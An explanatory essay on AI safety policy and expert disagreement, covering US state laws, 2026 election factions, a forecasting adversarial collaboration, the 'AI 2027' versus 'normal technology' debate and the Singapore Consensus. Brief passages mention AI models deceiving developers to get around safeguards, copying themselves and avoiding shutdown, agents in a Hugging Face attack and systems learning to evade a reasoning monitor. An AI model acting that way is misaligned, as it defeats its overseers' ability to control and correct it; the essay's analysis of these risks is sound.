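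The law is much weaker. The California State Assembly's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025) calls it "very light-touch." Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release, but the law sets no standard for either. An Assembly analysis of a July 2025 draft confirms that SB 53 dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

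New York and Illinois followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies above the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

| Duty in SB 1047 | What became of it |
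| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety plan | California and New York require one |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Illinois requires this from 2028 |
| Be able to shut a model down | Dropped in SB 53 |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Dropped in SB 53 |
| Pay up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million in California and New York |

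For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximum first penalty under SB 1047 would have been $100 million, compared with $1 million under the later laws. The smallest companies covered by the main duties have annual revenue of $500 million, so they take in $1 million about every 18 hours.

Requirements for disclosure and incident reporting therefore survived best, while the duties that could have stopped a release were dropped. Arnold and Toner had predicted fairly well what both camps could accept. But industry's preferences explain at least as much of the outcome, since publishing a plan costs a company far less than delaying a product.

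SB 53 still mainly reflects the safety advocates' rationale. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers must also report some incidents in which a model deceives them to get around safeguards. Skeptics get documents they can check for exaggeration, but they can't demand good tests. A company that tests a model with 20 questions and one that spends a month on realistic trials with hospital staff can both comply by accurately describing what they did.

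An audit doesn't necessarily fix this. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own plan, the company with 20 questions would pass as long as it had promised 20.

The White House has asked companies for audits through voluntary commitments rather than a law. Companies and President Trump signed these commitments, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are supposed to hire their auditors before those standards exist.

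Earlier that September, Trump had called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX." His administration could still support outside audits, which people with those fears had wanted for years. Skeptics find the accord's name less welcome. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence," a label that skeptics consider hype and that covers even a program for sorting job applications.

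### Allies at the polls

The November 2026 congressional elections showed that supporters of regulation were only loosely allied. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six factions in AI politics, three of which spent significant money on candidates. The "Tech Right," funded largely by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, spent $27.9 million opposing regulation. The other two, which Gage calls AI Safety and the AI Populists, spent $44.4 million between them. The campaign finance tracker that supplied these figures labels both "pro-safety."

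The AI Safety faction fears catastrophe and wants bipartisan support for binding rules on leading developers. It gets much of its money from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an affiliated non-profit. The AI Populists, whose funders include teachers' unions and Democratic donors, think the problem is who controls AI. They want to make it politically damaging to take the industry's money, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. They could easily see Anthropic's $40 million as part of the problem.

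Safety groups backed candidates from both parties, and their Democrats won while most of their Republicans lost. Wiener, one of the winners, took the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047. All 11 of the populist groups' targets lost, though the two groups shared at least one target. Gage warns against attributing too much of these results to the money, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

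None of these three factions is defined by doubt about what AI can do. The faction Gage calls AI Ethics had influence but spent nothing on the elections. Capability skeptics also disagree with populist politicians. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders for warning that AI could replace 97 million jobs. His staff had produced that figure by asking ChatGPT which occupations were vulnerable.

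Opponents of AI united most successfully against data centers. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with left-wing and right-wing populists on the same side. A voter who expects AI to be a failed investment and one who expects it to take everyone's job can both vote against a data center without having to give their reasons.

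## Three attempts to write the agreement down

In three projects between 2023 and 2025, people who disagreed about AI tried to write down where they agreed and where they didn't. One group looked for evidence that would change its members' minds, another published a joint essay, and a third drew up a list of research priorities.

### Twenty-two people and one question

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events a year or two ahead. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and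 generalists who knew the field. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff suggested the first candidates for the concerned group.

All 22 forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

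These skeptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe more than they doubted that it would become highly capable. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outthink people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. They count as capability skeptics mainly because they expected the effects to come slowly. When the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450.

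### How a crux moves a forecast

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas, partly in one-to-one video calls where each person had to summarize the other's view. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

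A concerned participant with the alias Yael put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%. Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that an evaluator would find these abilities, and would then raise the forecast to 30.5%. The two possible outcomes have to average out to today's forecast, so if no evaluator finds the abilities, Yael's forecast should be

(22.9% − 0.315 × 30.5%) / 0.685 = 19.4%.

The researchers calculated every participant's "if not" forecast this way. Blake, a skeptic, gave the finding a 15% chance and would hardly change their forecast if it came true.

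| | Yael | Blake | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast in 2023 | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| If an evaluator finds the abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If no evaluator finds them | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

To calculate how much the answer would narrow the gap on average, the researchers needed one probability for the finding, so they took the geometric mean of Yael's and Blake's odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The best crux in the study would therefore close about one point of the 22.7-point gap.

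Rosenberg and colleagues report the reduction as 5.35%, because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. They thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. For two forecasts *p* and *q*, their measure works out as

(*p* − *q*) × log₁₀ [*p*(1 − *q*) / *q*(1 − *p*)].

For Yael and Blake, this is 0.493 now, 0.696 if an evaluator finds the abilities and 0.401 if not. The expected value is 0.466, which is 5.35% lower than 0.493. (The researchers also give the new gap as 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off 22.7.)

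Yael and Blake were the median pair on this measure. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, 49 would converge most on the METR question. Only seven would converge most on the next best question.

### Evidence that persuades one side

Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one group. The table shows median forecasts for six events, all with a deadline around 2030. The groups began with median forecasts of 25% and 0.1%. The medians in a row can come from different people, so unlike Yael's numbers, they don't fit together exactly.

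| Event | Chance it happens (concerned / skeptics) | Chance of catastrophe if it does (concerned / skeptics) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster comes to see at least a 5% risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
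| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| The US government requires tests before AI is deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |

Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. If the alignment researchers became less worried, so would the concerned group, but the median skeptic's view would not change. This crux would therefore be expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think each group assumed that people it trusts would change their minds only for good reasons. They doubt that the participants were simply deferring to their friends.

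The METR question would bring the groups together mainly if 2030 passed without a positive finding. That is the likelier outcome, and it would lower the median concerned forecast to about 22.8%. A positive finding would make the median skeptic ten times as worried, but that skeptic gave it only a 1% chance. It could also lead to a dispute, since "avoiding shutdown" might mean renting computers from several companies or breaking into a secure data center, which is much harder. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 does not by itself meet the question's three conditions.

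Mandatory testing had no value as a crux for the median person in either group, and neither did faster US economic growth up to 2030. Both camps can support a law requiring tests, as many did in California, but passing it would not bring their views of the danger closer together.

The mathematical question appears to have been answered already. It asked whether an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem or one of the open problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both of those lists, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The question required only that prompts to an AI had identified the key pieces of the solution. Skeptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had. But participants had also said in 2023 that it would hardly change their forecasts about what they disagreed on. The concerned group's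 median forecast was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it did not, while the skeptics' were 0.12% and 0.10%.

### Why neither side moved much

Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a final survey, each group could describe the other's best arguments much as the other group did itself.

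Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of their possible later forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. Even a great deal of evidence by 2030 would also leave most of the 70 years from then to 2100 uncertain.

The groups also started from opposite defaults. Skeptics tended to list the things that would all have to go wrong for AI to wipe people out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that would all have to go right for people to survive. Suppose a skeptic thinks a catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a 25% chance. The risk is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If a concerned forecaster thinks survival requires five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The step probabilities are invented,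 but the resulting risks are close to the groups' real medians, even though the concerned forecaster is very optimistic about each step. Arguing over one step would not settle much while the groups disagree about which list is right.

The skeptics distrusted long chains of theory and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. They also thought the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants replied that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents.

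Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4. Yet concerned participants had often said that particular AI policies would not change their forecasts much. This is a problem for the method, because people may not know in advance what will persuade them.

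Their conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question involved a scenario with two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe in that scenario at 37%. When the group spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%. With only 11 people on each side, much of the ranking of cruxes below the top few could also be due to chance.

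*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration." Other adversarial collaborations seem to shift opinions somewhat more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars in these projects often run new studies together, while the 22 forecasters mostly had each other's arguments to consider.

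The groups were closer on a broader question. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people. Several skeptics also found their own low forecasts alarming. One thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. Like the fire-insurance argument of 2015, this reasoning lets people agree to act but doesn't settle how much to spend.

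### Two views of the next ten years

The second attempt involved two works from April 2025. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon have systems far more capable than any human. In one of its two endings, an AI with the wrong goals wipes out humanity.

The year in the title was early even for the people behind it. Three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for "strong AGI," meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, but faster and cheaper. By November 2025, their median dates were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

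In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that happen at different speeds: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into applications, and people and organizations adopt them. They expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so society has many chances to step in. Many limits on AI's power, such as regulations and habits, lie outside the system, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

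In the guide, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a middle ground between the two views is surprisingly hard to find. Each view is a connected set of assumptions about how technology affects the world, so combining parts of both risks contradiction. The two sides even have different cruxes. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, treated self-improving AI as a central question and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They replied that it was not a crux for them, because faster research inside a laboratory would not remove the obstacles outside it.

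They overstate the difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the same guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly but doubts that people can control a misaligned system already holds a middle position.

### The same proposals for different reasons

Two months later, both sides signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking AI defences, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

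The essay's main agreement is conditional, rather than a compromise between the two worldviews. Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology, and companies will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust it. If strong AGI arrived and people deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful, but they don't expect this to happen. They think building such a system would require long experience in the real world, and making language models larger in a laboratory would not be enough.

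The most important shared proposal is to invest in alignment research, since everyone agreed that nobody has solved alignment for current systems. The essay names four fields: readable chains of thought, mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight and the science of generalization. It also proposes safeguards that work even if alignment fails, and recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned.

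The two sides differ over how long those other safeguards will be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor mean fairly ordinary engineering, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a system no more access than its job requires. They wrote in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this and five of their other theses. In the joint essay, the *AI 2027* side agrees that such controls help with weaker systems, but says they don't help with superhuman ones. On that view, alignment research has to succeed before superhuman systems arrive, while for Narayanan and Kapoor it is one useful safeguard among several. The essay gives no budget, so the two sides didn't have to settle this disagreement to write it.

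The Hugging Face attack shows how each side could keep its position. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that a simple safeguard, OpenAI's reasoning monitor, would probably have caught the agents. The *AI 2027* group could reply that a leading AI company had not switched it on, and that a more capable system might learn to get past it.

Both sides also oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. The *AI 2027* group is more worried about AI, but thinks it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AIs, once someone has rigorously shown that they are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

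On transparency, the essay proposes that developers publish their safety measures, that independent auditors test systems during and after training, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. The *AI 2027* group wants transparency mainly to prevent a company from automating its own research in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to slow such a company, but agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. They also have a more everyday reason to support openness, since people can respond to a problem only if they know about it.

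The two sides also want more technical expertise in government for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can predict most of AI's social effects, so they want governments that can adapt quickly when something unexpected happens. This approach suits jobs such as coordinating defences that organizations other than AI companies have to put in place, which their essay mentions. The *AI 2027* group mainly needs officials who would recognize an intelligence explosion in time to act. An office that hired good engineers could do both jobs at first, but it would have to choose when its staff lacked time both to inspect a laboratory and to help hospitals.

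Stix and Maas warned in 2021 that an agreement can be too vague to produce any policy. The joint essay mostly avoids this problem because it names research fields and specifies when auditors should test. It is weakest on the burden audits would place on companies. Almost nobody opposes independent audits in general, but companies and legislators fight over who pays for them, what standard the auditor applies and whether a bad result stops a release.

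### The forecasts after a year

The joint forecast that has held up worst is that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within about a year, AI was discovering new mathematics. A defender could argue that some of this work wasn't independent, since people supplied the initial strategies. Progress may also be slower in experimental science, which needs laboratories. But the essay offered the forecast as part of a broader prediction that the world would look basically as it did in 2025, and mathematics has already changed too much to fit that prediction.

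Neither side has to change its worldview because of this. The *AI 2027* group's error was in the direction it feared, and Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on adoption, not capability. Self-improvement would challenge their view more, because they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. METR's finding that AI had probably accelerated research at Anthropic is therefore much more relevant to their view than a proof is.

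The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in 2026 that the normal-technology view seemed to fit much of the evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and radiologists' employment and pay were still rising. This is good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by then. But it doesn't favor either side of the joint essay, because the *AI 2027* group had also predicted a fairly normal economy until strong AGI arrives.

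In another forecast, still unresolved, both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore human experts on every capability benchmark that the developers of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 had reported. Narayanan and Kapoor have doubts about benchmarks, so that outcome would not trouble them.

Since the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor have put more emphasis on how powerful AI is, but they take the obstacles to its use as seriously as before.

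The essay ended with a promise to develop metrics that would show which future was coming, but it set no date. Some related work has gone ahead at Princeton. Narayanan and Kapoor had announced in their guide that they would turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early warning system for detecting when AI agents cross thresholds that matter for real work. Their group's test of how well agents write research papers could become one of the promised metrics if the *AI 2027* group agreed beforehand on what a good or bad result would mean.

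A metric is useful only if the two sides expect different results from it soon. Flight booking is a poor choice for now because failures before the end of the decade would surprise neither side. The *AI 2027* group thinks developers will probably fix such failures within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. How much AI speeds up AI research is a better choice because the answer could come within a year or two. But measuring this depends on companies sharing the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

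### A list with room for everyone

The third attempt involved many more people and addressed the milder question of what AI safety researchers should study. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore to agree on an answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* appeared in May. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark helped lead the work.

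The report sorts research into three groups. Risk assessment includes better measurement and support for outside audits. Development follows ordinary safety engineering, in which people specify what a system should do, design it and verify the result. Control includes monitoring systems after release, intervening when something goes wrong and helping society withstand the effects.

A skeptic can find precise, repeatable measurement on the list, and a safety advocate can find the risk of losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach of preparing society for surprises also fits. But suppose a funder with $10 million receives ten proposals, ranging from a better test of hospital software to a method for detecting deception. If all ten fit the list and together cost $50 million, the funder can't use the list to choose among them.

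The report singles out some research as a good place for cooperation because even rival companies and countries would gain from sharing the results, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. This helps diplomats, but it selects work that is safe to share, which may not be the work that matters most. A method for verifying that a rival is keeping an agreement might easily qualify, while a study of a company's most capable unreleased model might not.

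A more selective list would probably have had fewer supporters. The IAPS survey and AI Forge were more selective, but the survey relied on a handful of answers, and AI Forge relied on the companies that sell AI and the agencies that want to use it.
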